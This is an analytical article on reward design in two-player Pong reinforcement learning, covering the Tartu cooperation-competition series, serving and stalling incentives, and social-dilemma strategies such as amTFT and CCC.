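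With a penalty of f for not serving, serving is better when p(1 + ρ) − 1 > −f, or equivalently p > (1 − f)/(1 + ρ). With f = 1, this threshold falls to zero for every ρ above −1. At ρ = −1, the penalty for losing the ball equals the penalty for not serving, but a good rally delays the loss for a long time while the penalty for not serving recurs every two seconds, so serving is still better. An agent that knew how much time was left would do best to serve at the last moment. The cartridge has no such timer, so the screen presumably doesn't show one, and an agent that sees only the screen would have to serve early to be safe.

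When a player receives the penalty, the opponent receives nothing, so the two rewards add up to −1 and the game is no longer purely zero-sum, as the documentation acknowledges. This matters little once both agents serve in time, because neither is penalized. Earlier in training, both agents can have negative totals at once, and an agent's total reward no longer shows how far it is ahead or behind. Giving the opponent +1 for each penalty would restore the zero sum, and would amount to awarding it a point.

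### Other remedies

A small penalty for each step on which the ball is out of play would also discourage stalling. At γ = 0.99, a penalty of c per step adds up to 100c for an agent that never serves, so with c = 0.01 stalling is already as bad as losing a ball immediately. The penalty must stop when the ball is in play. If it applies on every step, waiting and playing are penalized equally, and the agents gain a reason to end the game. At 20–20 under the shared penalty for misses, a miss gives each agent −1 and ends the game, while keeping the ball in play forever gives each agent −100c. With c above 0.01, the pair would do better to miss on purpose.

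A reward of b for each return makes playing more attractive instead. If a rally contains n returns and each agent makes half of them, then without discounting the rally is worth −1 + bn/2 to each agent under the shared penalty, which is positive when b exceeds 2/n. For a pair that averages 655 returns, a b of just over 0.003 would be enough. Early in training, when a rally may contain only one return, b would have to exceed 2, so a small reward does little to prevent stalling when the agents most need practice. A large reward can make prolonging a rally worth more than winning it, even to competing agents, and rewards for touching the ball can also cause stalling.

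An automatic serve avoids these problems because it leaves the rewards unchanged. The Farama Foundation's *Environments* page recommends something similar for games such as Breakout and Tennis, which stay frozen until the player presses a button. The experimenter's code presses it at the start and after each lost life. An automatic serve is probably the best remedy for Pong if the aim is to train long rallies, but it prevents an agent from waiting for an opening, and the experimenter loses a useful sign of whether the agents expect to gain by playing.

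It would be better for an automatic serve to come after a random delay than a fixed one. According to the same page, Atari games are entirely deterministic, so an agent can do well by memorising a sequence of actions and ignoring the screen. Accidental serves come at irregular moments, which makes memorising harder, and a fixed delay would remove that irregularity.

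## Moving the scoring reward in Pong from +1 to −1

At ρ = 0 the Pong agents had already stopped choosing to serve, but no other pair in the series had shorter rallies. Rallies of hundreds of hits appeared only at ρ = −0.75. Slow serves and long rallies therefore emerge at different values of ρ, although they look like parts of the same cooperative play under the shared penalty.

Tampuu and colleagues changed only ρ from one pair to the next. The last column of the table follows from the first because every rally ends with one miss, so a pair that averages b hits per rally misses one ball in b + 1.

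| Scoring reward (ρ) | Paddle-bounces per rally | Wall-bounces per paddle hit | Share of balls missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (opposed) | 7.15 ± 1.01 | 0.87 ± 0.08 | 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 7.58 ± 0.71 | 0.83 ± 0.06 | 11.7% |
| 0.5 | 6.93 ± 0.49 | 0.64 ± 0.03 | 12.6% |
| 0.25 | 4.49 ± 0.43 | 1.11 ± 0.07 | 18.2% |
| 0 | 4.31 ± 0.25 | 0.78 ± 0.05 | 18.8% |
| −0.25 | 5.21 ± 0.36 | 0.60 ± 0.05 | 16.1% |
| −0.5 | 6.20 ± 0.20 | 0.38 ± 0.04 | 13.9% |
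| −0.75 | 409.50 ± 535.24 | 0.02 ± 0.01 | 0.24% |
| −1 (shared) | 654.66 ± 542.67 | 0.01 ± 0.00 | 0.15% |

Rally length barely changes between ρ = 1 and 0.5, which the group takes as a sign that learning is not very sensitive to the size of the reward in that range. Rallies then shorten by about a third between 0.5 and 0.25, reach their minimum of 4.3 hits at ρ = 0, and recover to 6.2 at −0.5, which is still shorter than under opposed rewards. At the next value, −0.75, rallies average 410 hits.

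Members of the group wrote in Robohub that the change from competition to collaboration was smooth, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. The journal version instead reports an abrupt increase in paddle-bounces. Its text places the increase at ρ = 0.75, which must be a misprint for −0.75, the value in its figure caption and in the 2015 table.

Rally length exaggerates differences between good players, because halving the misses roughly doubles the rally. But the jump also appears in the share of missed balls, which falls by nearly 14 percentage points between rewards of −0.5 and −0.75 and changes by no more than 6 points at any other step.

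### Flatter shots before longer rallies

Wall-bounces per hit show no steady trend while ρ is positive. They fall to 0.64 at ρ = 0.5, then rise to 1.11 at ρ = 0.25, the highest value in the series. A wall-bounce from the serve counts for more when rallies are shorter, but one such bounce adds 0.22 per hit at ρ = 0.25 and 0.14 at ρ = 0.5, so it explains less than a fifth of the rise. The group does not explain the peak, which may be peculiar to that pair of agents.

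Wall-bounces fall more consistently below zero, dropping at every step from ρ = 0 to −1 and roughly halving between 0 and −0.5, from 0.78 to 0.38. Longer rallies slightly reduce the serve's effect on this figure, but this explains at most 0.07 of the drop. The pairs at −0.25 and −0.5 therefore returned the ball flatter than the pair at 0, although their rallies were still short. This is the best sign in the data that a negative ρ changed how agents played before it changed how long they could keep the ball in play.

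### The best play once the ball is moving

In the journal version, Tampuu and colleagues work out how two equally skilled agents should play. If ρ is zero or positive, an agent should always try to score, because scoring carries no penalty and may save it from conceding later. If ρ is −1, scoring is penalized as much as conceding, so an agent can limit its losses only by keeping the ball in play.

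When the scoring reward, ρ, is between −1 and 0, an endless rally is still the best result for both agents. But if they are not skilful enough to sustain one, or the ball is moving too fast, one of them will soon miss. Each agent then does better to try to score and take the smaller penalty, ρ, than to risk missing and getting −1.

When the scoring reward ρ is −0.5, for example, each agent gets 0 for an endless rally, −0.5 for scoring, −0.75 on average for a contest with even odds, and −1 for conceding. This is the payoff order of a Stag Hunt. An agent whose partner keeps the ball alive has nothing to gain by attacking, but an agent that plays safe against an attacker gets the worst result. When ρ is between 0 and 1, scoring pays more than an endless rally, so each agent is better off attacking, although together they lose 1 − ρ on every ball.

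The group expected play to become more cooperative as ρ fell from −0.25 to −1, and the wall-bounce data fit this. However, the group stated this expectation only in the journal version, two years after first publishing the results, so the fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

### How long a rally has to last

The condition that a miss must not be too near can be made more exact with an example. Suppose an agent can score now for certain, or can play on for n time steps, after which each side is equally likely to miss. This is a simplification that ignores later rallies, and in the real game a steep shot only makes a point more likely. Scoring now gives ρ. Playing on gives

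γⁿ × (ρ − 1)/2 = −γⁿ(1 − ρ)/2

For negative ρ, playing on is better when γⁿ is less than −2ρ/(1 − ρ). With γ = 0.99, the rally has to last this much longer (the times assume 60 frames per second):

| ρ | Playing on is better after | In playing time |
|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | about 91 steps | 6 seconds |
| −0.5 | about 40 steps | 2.7 seconds |
| −0.75 | about 15 steps | 1 second |
| −1 | any delay at all | – |

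At ρ = 0 no delay is long enough, since scoring costs nothing and every future miss might be the agent's own.

Later rallies could move these thresholds in either direction. When ρ is below zero, the next rally can only reduce the agent's total reward, so the agent has a reason to prolong the current one. But it also has a reason to score, because the agent that scores gets the serve and can delay the next rally by not pressing the button. If it concedes, when the next rally starts depends on its opponent.

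### Why the rallies might lengthen so suddenly

The thresholds fall gradually, from 91 steps to 40 to 15, so they do not produce a jump by themselves. The jump could occur because each agent's best play depends on the other's. If the other agent attacks, the rally will end soon, so n is small and attacking is the best reply. If the other agent returns everything at a comfortable height, n is large and playing on is better. Each style therefore sustains itself, and a pair that moves partway towards one has reason to go further.

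The same feedback affects how much an agent gains by learning to return the ball. Under the shared penalty, a return that postpones the miss by only 15 steps improves the agent's result from −1 to −0.86, while one that postpones it by 100 steps improves it to −0.37. A more reliable partner makes each return worth more, so as one agent improves, the other has more reason to improve too.

On this account, ρ = −0.75 is favourable because continuing is worthwhile if the agents expect just one more second of play, which even mediocre players can manage. At ρ = −0.25, they need to expect six more seconds.

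The example explains less well why the pair at −0.5 did not reach long rallies. The group does not report how long the ball takes to cross the field. If it takes about a second, the threshold of 40 steps is less than three crossings. This pair's rallies averaged six hits, so playing on would then already have been the better choice for much of an average rally.

This pair played the flattest shots of any pair with short rallies, so the agents may have been trying to keep the ball in play and failing. If so, they differed from the pair at −0.75 mainly in skill, and longer training might have closed the gap.

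Tampuu and colleagues suggest in 2015 that more accurate Q-values might bring clear cooperation at higher values of ρ and earlier in training. Better estimates should help the agents tell a good return from a poor one. But the networks were known to overestimate future rewards, and an agent that overestimates the rewards from the rest of a rally is more likely to keep it going. Correcting that error alone could just as well mean that cooperation appears only at lower values of ρ.

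One could test the feedback explanation by taking the pair trained at −1 and continuing its training at −0.5. If both styles of play sustain themselves, this pair should keep its long rallies, even though a pair trained from scratch at −0.5 never developed them. If its rallies fall back to six hits, a reward of −0.5 is too weak to support cooperation. In Robohub, the group raises the related question of how quickly an agent can switch from collaborative to competitive play, but leaves it open.

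### The short rallies around zero

Rallies shortened as ρ fell from 0.5 to 0, and the theory of best play does not explain why. Under that theory, trying to score is best at all of these values, so the agents should have played much the same way throughout.

One possible reason is that agents gain less from defending. If a rally will soon end with even odds, returning the ball instead of missing it raises an agent's expected reward from −1 to (ρ − 1)/2, a gain of (1 + ρ)/2. This gain is 1 at ρ = 1 but only 0.5 at ρ = 0. Returning the ball is still the better choice, but errors in a network's estimates can more easily obscure a smaller gain. The gain keeps shrinking when ρ is below zero, yet rallies get longer again. Agents also have less reason to attack in that range, and their flatter shots are presumably easier to return.

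The size of the rewards may also have differed. The absolute values of ρ and −1 add up to 2 at either end of the series but only 1 in the middle, which Tampuu and colleagues corrected by rescaling in the journal version. If the corrected total is 2 throughout, the reward for conceding at ρ = 0 is −2 instead of −1. This rescaling multiplies every Q-value by the same number, so the best policy stays the same, but the rewards are easier to distinguish from the network's errors.

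The 2015 version does not mention this correction. If its pairs trained on the uncorrected rewards, the reward signal was weakest at ρ = 0, where the rallies were also shortest, so weak rewards rather than mixed incentives may partly explain the dip. A missing correction cannot explain the jump, though, because the uncorrected totals are the same at −0.5 as at 0.5 and the same at −0.75 as at 0.75, yet only the pair at −0.75 produced rallies of hundreds of hits.

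The journal's description of the corrected series again includes the jump at −0.75 and a downward trend in wall-bounces below zero. But it describes wall-bounces as equally high for all ρ ≥ 0. That fits the 2015 figures poorly, since they range from 0.64 to 1.11. Either the numbers changed or the group disregarded the differences.

### Rallies that lock in and rallies that fail

At ρ = −0.75, the ten test games averaged 410 hits per rally, with a spread of 535. Because a rally cannot have fewer than zero hits, a spread larger than the average means the games cannot have been scattered evenly around it. At least one game must have averaged more than 1,000 hits per rally, while others fell far short of 410.

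The group attributes the large spreads at −0.75 and −1 to agents that sometimes reach the endless rally. The size of the spread at −0.75 supports this. If every ball had carried the same small risk of a miss, game averages would have differed by only 60 to 90 hits, because each game contains at least 21 rallies. The actual spread was at least six times as large, which means that some rallies settled into the flat exchange along the edge and went on almost without limit, while others ended before the paddles got there.

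According to the journal version, the pair at −0.75 failed to reach the flat exchange in two of its games, while the pair at −1 reached it in every game. The difference between the pairs therefore seems to be how often they settled into this exchange. Their average rally lengths, 410 and 655, differ by only about one standard error, so ten games each are too few to show that the second pair tends to have longer rallies.

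The small spreads higher up the table are just as odd. At ρ = −0.5, the games averaged 6.20 hits per rally with a spread of only 0.20. If the players had had the same 13.9% chance of missing every ball, some rallies would have ended at once and others would have lasted twenty hits, and the game averages would have had a spread of between 1.0 and 1.5. The actual rallies must have been much more alike, with most ending after about six hits.

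This suggests that the pair kept failing at the same point. Because the game is deterministic and testing included so few random moves, a pair could easily have played nearly the same rally over and over. The obstacle may have been the moment when the ball speeds up, which the agents' Q-values indicate is dangerous. A pair that got past that point would have much longer rallies without being much better at anything else. The jump at −0.75 would then overstate how much the agents' policies changed.

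### One trained pair for each value

Each row of the table is based on ten games between the same two networks, not ten training runs. Tampuu and colleagues do not mention training a second pair at any value of ρ in either version of the study. They write that their method produced consistent results across the tasks, but give no figures for repeated training.

Hits fell from 6.93 at ρ = 0.5 to 4.49 at ρ = 0.25, a drop the group calls significant. The drop is many times larger than the noise in the test games, so these two pairs certainly played differently. But one pair at each value is not enough to tell whether the reward caused the difference.

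The series as a whole is stronger evidence than any single row. Of the nine pairs, only the two with the lowest ρ found the endless rally. If ρ made no difference and two pairs had found it by luck, the chance that they would be these two is 1 in 36. Wall-bounces also fall at each step across the five values of ρ from 0 to −1, which would happen by luck once in 120 times. It is therefore fairly safe to say that a strongly negative ρ promotes long, flat rallies.

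The reward value at which the change happens is much less certain. If half of all pairs trained at −0.5 and half of those trained at −0.75 would find the endless rally, one pair could easily fail at −0.5 and another succeed at −0.75 by chance, with no real threshold between the two values. The peak in wall-bounces at 0.25 also rests on a single pair.

The journal version may contain a partial replication. If the group trained new pairs when it introduced the corrected rewards, then the jump appeared at the same value in two separate series. But the 2015 version may have left the correction out of its description, in which case the results in both versions come from the same pairs. The journal version comes with an archive of the data behind its figures, including the averages of individual games, so readers can at least calculate medians. To locate the threshold, someone would have to train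 perhaps ten pairs at each of several values between −0.25 and −1 and report how many ever lock in.

### Later experiments

No well-known study has done this. A student project in the UCLA RL Course (2022) drew on the Tartu experiment but rewarded each agent with its own score minus its opponent's, which covers only the competitive end of the series. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025) includes Cooperative Pong, which rewards agents for every time step the ball stays in bounds. The paper tests how well different algorithms learn to cooperate under a fixed reward, and has no counterpart to ρ.

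*Hierarchical Policy Design for Sample-Efficient Learning of Robot Table Tennis Through Self-Play* (2018) compares a cooperative reward scheme with an adversarial one. In the cooperative scheme, players get a point for each hit and another each time they land the ball on the other side. In the adversarial scheme, the winner of the rally gets a point, and hits and good landings earn a tenth of a point. Like the Tartu group's first comparison, this one covers only two extremes. It also changes the rewards for returning the ball and for winning at the same time, so it cannot separate their effects.

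The closest follow-up, Muszyński, Hofmann and Wang's *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution* (2021), searches for rewards instead of fixing them in advance. They trained a deep Q-network to control the right paddle in Pong. They divided the screen into three areas: behind the left paddle, between the paddles and behind the right paddle. Each reward signal assigned 0 or 1 to each area, which makes eight possible signals, and the agent received the value for the ball's area at every time step. They trained agents on several signals at once, tested them after every million steps, and discarded the signal that did worst on each of three goals (winning, losing and keeping the ball in play).

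The signal that survived rewarded the agent both while the ball was between the paddles and when it scored by getting the ball past the left paddle. The agent went unrewarded only when it missed the ball itself. The more obvious way to keep the ball in play is to reward the agent only while the ball is between the paddles. Apart from a constant 1 per time step, the surviving signal is close to the Tartu scheme with ρ = 0, which penalises conceding, neither rewards nor penalises scoring, and produced the shortest rallies in the Tartu series.

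The constant may explain some of the contrast, because it gives the agent a reason to prolong a game that ends at 21 points. The opponent probably matters too, because Muszyński and colleagues trained only one side, whereas at ρ = 0 in the Tartu experiment both agents were learning and each had a reason to attack first.

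## Pong as a social dilemma

At ρ = 0.5, a Pong agent gains by scoring, but the two agents together lose half a point each time one scores. Lerer and Peysakhovich built a test game, the Pong Player's Dilemma, around this conflict. An agent receives +1 for scoring and −2 for conceding. Halving both rewards gives the Tartu scheme with ρ = 0.5 and leaves the best policy unchanged.

Each point costs the pair 1 in total, so the agents do best together when nobody scores. To see what each could gain by breaking ranks, Lerer and Peysakhovich trained some agents to cooperate and others to compete, then matched them in games of fixed length. The table gives the average total reward of the agent named on the left:

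| | Partner cooperates | Partner competes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | −1 | −26 |
| Agent competes | 13 | −7 |

In the notation for social dilemmas, R = −1, S = −26, T = 13 and P = −7. An agent does better to attack whether the other agent cooperates (T > R, the greed motive) or attacks (P > S, the fear motive). Taking turns at exploiting each other would leave the agents worse off than cooperating, because T + S is −13 and 2R is −2. The game is therefore a Prisoner's Dilemma.

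### Own reward and summed reward

The cooperating and competing agents differed only in their training rewards. Each competing agent received only its own reward, +1 when it scored and −2 when the other player scored. Each cooperating agent received the sum of both players' rewards, so whenever either one scored, both received 1 − 2 = −1, the same shared penalty as in the Tartu experiment.

Lerer and Peysakhovich trained 18 replicates under each scheme, using A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic) rather than Q-learning. The network took in the screen at 42 by 42 pixels, along with its change since the previous frame, and produced a probability for each action and an estimate of future reward. When an action turned out better than the estimate, training made that action more probable. Training ran 38 copies of the game in parallel, for a total of 38,000 games.

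Agents trained on their own reward tried to score, while agents trained on the sum of both agents' rewards hit the ball gently back and forth. Each point lowers the pair's total payoff by 1, so a competing pair with payoffs of −7 each must have played about 14 points per match, and a cooperating pair with −1 each about two.

The main weakness of the Tartu result was that it came from only one trained pair for each reward scheme. Lerer and Peysakhovich's eighteen replicates make a fluke unlikely. They also show that cooperation doesn't depend on the optimism of Q-learning, which comes from taking the highest of several uncertain estimates, because A3C never does this. The two experiments are not fully independent, however, because both used the Tartu group's two-player version of Pong.

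They also do not report the Tartu group's measures of paddle-bounces, wall-bounces and serving time. They describe gentle rallies, but without the bounce counts it is unclear whether their agents found the horizontal rally at the edge. Serving time matters because a pair that loses one ball and then never serves again also finishes a fixed-length match close to zero, so part of the cooperative score could come from stalling.

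### What an attacker does to a cooperator

A competing agent gets an average reward of 13 against a cooperator, and the cooperator gets −26. Both rewards are possible only if the competitor scores 13 points on average and the cooperator scores none. Two competing agents would have split about the same number of points evenly.

The cooperator doesn't try to score, and because it has only practised with a partner that plays easy balls, it has had little reason to learn to return difficult ones. Agents trained on the summed reward do well with each other but very badly against opponents that play to win.

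Training on an agent's own reward doesn't produce a cautious cooperator either, meaning one that cooperates with partners that cooperate and retaliates against those that do not. Such an agent needs to remember what its partner did, and the Pong agents have no memory beyond the last change on the screen. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) argues that in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a policy without memory can sustain only mutual defection, while one bit of memory is enough for cooperation.

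Tit-for-tat needs only one bit of information, because it starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move. With the usual payoffs of T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, it is a best response to itself when the discount factor γ is at least (T − R)/(R − S) = 2/3. When γ is lower, a partner gains by alternating between defecting and cooperating. A harsher rule, which defects forever once the partner has defected, needs a γ of only 1/2 because the partner loses more future reward by defecting.

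Memory makes these policies possible, but learners may still not find them. Lerer and Peysakhovich gave simple learners a record of the last round in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and even started each game as though both players had just cooperated. The learners cooperated reliably only when the reward for defecting was so low that cooperating was best whatever the partner did. In Pong, the researchers therefore programmed the retaliation themselves.

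### Approximate Markov tit-for-tat

Pong has no single move that counts as defecting, so an agent cannot simply copy its partner's last one. Approximate Markov tit-for-tat, or amTFT, instead estimates how much the partner gained by departing from cooperative play. The agent keeps both kinds of trained policy, cooperative and competitive, and chooses between them as follows:

1. At each time step, the agent compares its partner's action with the one the cooperative policy recommends. If the two are the same, the partner's gain is zero.
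2. If they differ, the agent simulates many continuations of the game. Half begin with the partner's actual action and half with the recommended one, and both players cooperate from then on. The difference in the partner's average reward is its estimated gain, which Lerer and Peysakhovich call a debit.
3. The agent adds up these debits and keeps cooperating as long as the total stays below a threshold.
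4. When the total passes the threshold, the agent uses further simulations to work out how many steps of competitive play would cost the partner more than α times the debit, where α is greater than 1. It competes for that long, resets the total to zero and goes back to cooperating.

As an invented example, suppose the threshold is 0.5 and α is 2. The partner plays a steep shot that scores in 30% of the simulations, while the recommended flat shot never scores. The debit is 0.3, which is below the threshold, so the agent keeps cooperating. A second such shot raises the debit to 0.6, so the punishment has to lower the partner's reward by more than 1.2 (twice the debit). Competing for a whole match lowers each player's reward by about 6 (from −1 to −7), so about a fifth of a match is enough.

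Lerer and Peysakhovich prove that, if the rule uses exact values and mutual competition is bad enough for the players, even a partner that knows the rule does best by cooperating whenever the agent does. In practice the simulations are inexact. A higher threshold tolerates more error but leaves more defection unpunished, and a higher α deters defection more strongly but makes false alarms more harmful.

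### Why the Grim trigger fails

Comparing only the partner's actions with the recommended ones would take much less computation. Lerer and Peysakhovich tested a rule that does this, called Grim, which switches to competitive play for the rest of the match as soon as the two differ. In Pong, Grim behaved almost exactly like an agent that always competes. Two Grim agents playing each other got −7 each, and Grim won by about 11 points to 2 even against a cooperator.

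Grim works poorly in Pong because many different actions lead to the same result. While the ball is travelling away, a paddle can move up and come back later, or stay where it is, and return the ball equally well. The trained policies also choose actions by probability, so two identical networks will often act differently. If a partner's action matched the recommendation 95% of the time, Grim would still be cooperating after 100 time steps in only 0.6% of matches.

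With amTFT, a harmless difference in how a partner plays produces a debit that averages zero, so amTFT can cooperate with a partner that has learned a slightly different way of cooperating. Such differences become a more serious problem in cross-play.

### Judging a partner by the score

Simulating the game after every unexpected action takes a lot of computing. A companion paper, *Consequentialist Conditional Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Imperfect Information* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017), proposed a simpler rule, CCC, under which an agent looks only at its own total reward. The agent cooperates if the total is above a threshold and competes otherwise.

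The threshold changes over the match and comes from simulated games:

threshold = (1 − α) × (a poor result between two cooperators) + α × (the average result of a cooperator against a competitor)

Here α lies between 0 and 1 and sets how lenient the agent is, which differs from its role in amTFT. The "poor result" is a low percentile of the simulated scores, which allows for bad luck. Suppose that late in a match the poor result is −2 (an invented figure) and α = 0.05. A cooperator gets about −24 against a competitor in this study, so the threshold is 0.95 × (−2) + 0.05 × (−24) = −3.1. An agent that has conceded one point without scoring has −2 and keeps cooperating. After conceding a second point, it has −4 and starts to compete.

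If the agent wins enough points by competing, its total rises back above the threshold and it resumes cooperating. Its partner can speed this up by letting it score.

The guarantees for CCC hold only in the long run. A CCC agent's average reward approaches the cooperative level when its partner cooperates steadily. A partner that keeps the agent's average below the threshold ends up with no more than it would get from mutual competition. The proof assumes that long-run averages do not depend on how the game starts, and that mixing some competitive play into cooperation never lowers an agent's reward against a cooperator. Peysakhovich and Lerer acknowledge that the second assumption may not strictly hold in Pong.

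### How the rules compare

Lerer and Peysakhovich assess each rule by three numbers. S(X, Y) is the average total reward of an agent using rule X against a partner using rule Y, where C means always cooperating and D means always competing.

- SelfMatch is S(X, X), the reward of an agent that meets another agent with the same rule.
- Safety is S(X, D) − S(D, D). It compares the agent's reward against a competitor with what it would have got by competing too. A large negative number means that competitors can exploit it.
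- IncentC is S(C, X) − S(D, X), the amount a partner gains by always cooperating with the agent instead of always competing. It has to be positive for cooperation to pay.

Peysakhovich and Lerer measured these again with the same 18 trained pairs. All rows except Grim's come from their tournament:

| Rule | SelfMatch | Safety | IncentC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 0 | −18.4 | −12.3 |
| Always compete | −5.9 | 0 | −18.4 |
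| amTFT | −1.6 | −5.2 | 2.6 |
| CCC | 0 | −4.6 | 3.3 |
| Grim (earlier tournament) | −7 | 0 | −18 |

Only amTFT and CCC make cooperation worthwhile for a partner, and they lose far less to a competitor than an agent that always cooperates does. CCC does slightly better on all three measures, though it is the simpler rule.

The earlier results for amTFT are inconsistent. Lerer and Peysakhovich's summary gives it a Safety of −1 and an IncentC of 2.5, but the match averages in their appendix imply −4 and 0. An IncentC of 0 would mean that a partner gains nothing by cooperating. The later tournament agrees better with the appendix on Safety and with the summary on IncentC, so amTFT probably rewards cooperation but is easier to exploit than the summary suggests. In the appendix's match averages, it loses to a competitor by about nine points to six.

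These numbers are weak evidence of what the agents learned by themselves, because training produced the two ways of playing but the researchers wrote the rules for switching between them. As tested, amTFT and CCC also need to simulate the game, using a trained policy in place of the partner.

### When losses are rare and large

A player's score can be a poor guide to its partner's behaviour. Peysakhovich and Lerer created a version of the game they call the Risky Pong Player's Dilemma, which keeps the reward of +1 for scoring but changes the penalty for conceding. An agent that concedes loses 2/p points with probability p and nothing otherwise. They set p to 0.1, so the agent loses 20 points one time in ten. The average loss is still 2 points, and they reused the agents trained on the ordinary game.

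| Rule, in matches of 1,000 time steps | SelfMatch | Safety | IncentC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | −0.7 | −23.6 | −12.8 |
| Always compete | −5.8 | 0 | −22.6 |
| amTFT | −3.6 | −3.1 | 2.5 |
| CCC | −0.2 | −12.2 | −5.7 |

A partner now gains 5.7 by competing against CCC. In 59% of matches (0.9⁵), the agent loses nothing from the partner's first five points, so it has no reason to retaliate during that time. If the partner scores 13 times, the agent is never penalized in about a quarter of matches and may never detect the partner's competitive play. When a penalty does come, the partner has often already scored most of its points. A longer match would help CCC, because the agent's average reward would eventually reveal that the partner is competing.

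The amTFT agent estimates the average value of a shot, so it doesn't have to wait for the loss. Its partner still does better by cooperating, but two amTFT agents cooperate much less well than before, scoring −3.6 each instead of −1.6. This is probably because rare losses of 20 make the simulated averages noisy, so the agents sometimes punish each other for harmless shots. Peysakhovich and Lerer note that the simulations now need large batches, but they do not discuss this drop.

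### Partners that learn

Lerer and Peysakhovich used Coins, a game played on a small grid, to test whether an agent can teach its partner to cooperate. A player earns 1 point for collecting any coin, but the other player loses 2 points if the coin is in their colour. New agents learned to take every coin when they trained against an agent that always cooperated, but learned to leave the other player's coins alone when they trained against amTFT.

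The same experiment failed in Pong. Lerer and Peysakhovich explain that the threat of competitive play works only if the learner discounts future rewards very little, and that A3C was unstable under those conditions. In the tournament for the risky version, which has the same average rewards, agents each score about 5 points less over 1,000 steps, or 0.005 per step, when they compete than when they cooperate. With γ = 0.99, even an endless punishment at that rate has a present value of only about 0.5, while a successful attack earns 1 at once. The discount factor would have to be above roughly 0.995 for the threat to outweigh a single certain point.

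Changing the teacher's rewards is another option. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) did this with language models in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a matrix game. It changed the teacher's payoffs so that the teacher gained most from mutual cooperation, and let the teacher influence how its partner learned. All five runs ended in mutual cooperation, even though the partner's payoffs stayed the same. But players see the consequences of a choice immediately in a matrix game, unlike in Pong.

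### Incentives between learners

Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, objects that rules like amTFT and CCC can only switch between full cooperation and full defection. In Pong, where a shot can be more or less steep, an agent might do better to match its partner's degree of cooperation. Baumann sketches such a rule and also tests a different approach, in which a separate planning agent learns to give the players extra rewards and penalties. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, this raised the probability of mutual cooperation from almost zero to 98.7%. When he switched the planner off, the probability fell to 0.5%, but in a Stag Hunt, where cooperation is already an equilibrium, it stayed at 99.6%. Results in a version of Coins were mixed and varied widely between runs.

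Players can also change their incentives by exchanging part of their rewards. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) defines a game's symmetrical self-interest level as the largest share of its own reward that each player can keep while the dilemma is still resolved. For two players, this level can't be lower than one half, at which point both receive the same reward.

Applied to the Pong Player's Dilemma, reward exchange reproduces much of the Tartu series. An agent that keeps a share s of its own reward and receives 1 − s of its partner's gets 3s − 2 for scoring and 1 − 3s for conceding. Rescaling these so that conceding costs 1 gives the equivalent ρ:

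| Share kept (s) | Reward for scoring | Reward for conceding | Equivalent ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −2 | 0.5 |
| 0.67 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 0.56 | −0.33 | −0.67 | −0.5 |
| 0.52 | −0.43 | −0.57 | −0.75 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |

In theory, an agent no longer gains by attacking a cooperator once each agent keeps two thirds of its own reward and shares the rest. The Tartu pairs, however, reached long rallies only at ρ = −0.75, which corresponds to keeping 52%. If those results are a good guide, agents have to share considerably more reward to learn cooperation than to make it worthwhile.

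*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) offers a way to measure this gap. It first trains selfish agents, then gradually raises the share of reward they exchange until they begin to cooperate. In Pong, this would show how much reward agents that already attack must exchange before they stop. Agents that start out cooperating might need to exchange less, so it would be worth also running the procedure in reverse, starting with cooperating agents and lowering the share.

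Other recent methods let the players penalise each other. *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) gives each agent a network that learns which of a partner's actions would most reduce the agent's own reward. The agent gives up some of its own reward to penalise the partner for such actions, and does so less often if earlier penalties haven't worked. In Coins, over five training runs, this produced a combined reward of 24.6, compared with 0.01 when the researchers removed the network that detects harmful actions. The agents learned which actions to penalise, but the researchers set the size of the penalty. In Coins it was up to 1.1 per offence, just above the 1 point an agent earns by taking a coin.

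A fixed penalty stops working if the rewards in the game grow. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) introduces DRIVE, a method that avoids this by having the agents calculate the incentives from their own rewards. An agent whose result is at least as good as expected reports its reward to the other agent, which replies with its own average reward minus the reported one. The first agent adds this number to its reward, and the other subtracts it from its own. After repeated one-sided defection in a Prisoner's Dilemma, the payoff for defecting against a cooperator (T) and the payoff for cooperating against a defector (S) are swapped, so the defector gets the worst result.

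Altmann and colleagues tested DRIVE in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, Coins and a 12-player harvesting game, with 20 runs each. They made all rewards grow steadily, jump, decay towards zero or fluctuate during training. DRIVE kept the agents cooperating, except for brief dips when rewards neared zero, while a method with fixed payments usually lost cooperation. These changes affected every agent's rewards in the same way and left the dilemma intact, whereas lowering ρ in Pong changes the value of scoring relative to conceding. DRIVE also relies on the agents to report their rewards truthfully.

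It might not be enough for Pong in any case. Most time steps in Pong carry no reward, so an agent's average reward is close to zero. When one agent scores and reports +1, the other would reply with about −1. If the conceding agent makes no report, the scorer ends up with about 0 and the other with −2 + 1 = −1. These are the rewards in the Tartu scheme with ρ = 0, which produced the shortest rallies.

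*Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas* (2026) presents a method that leaves the designer less to calculate. It ranks examples of group behaviour by how well the group withstands disruption, then infers a reward function that favours the higher-ranked examples. Agents trained on the inferred rewards kept a shared system going for longer and had fewer collapses. So far, the method needs full knowledge of the game's state and of when disruptions occur. For Pong, the designer would still have to decide how to rank rallies, and ranking them by length alone would specify cooperation almost as directly as the shared penalty does.

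## Keepaway soccer: holding or passing to keep possession

Unlike the Pong agents that learned to keep the ball in play, agents in keepaway soccer face opponents trying to take it. Three keepers try to keep the ball from two takers inside a 20-by-20-metre square. Each keeper's reward is the time until its team loses the ball, whichever keeper has it. The reward favours neither holding nor passing, so the keepers have to learn when each makes possession last longer.

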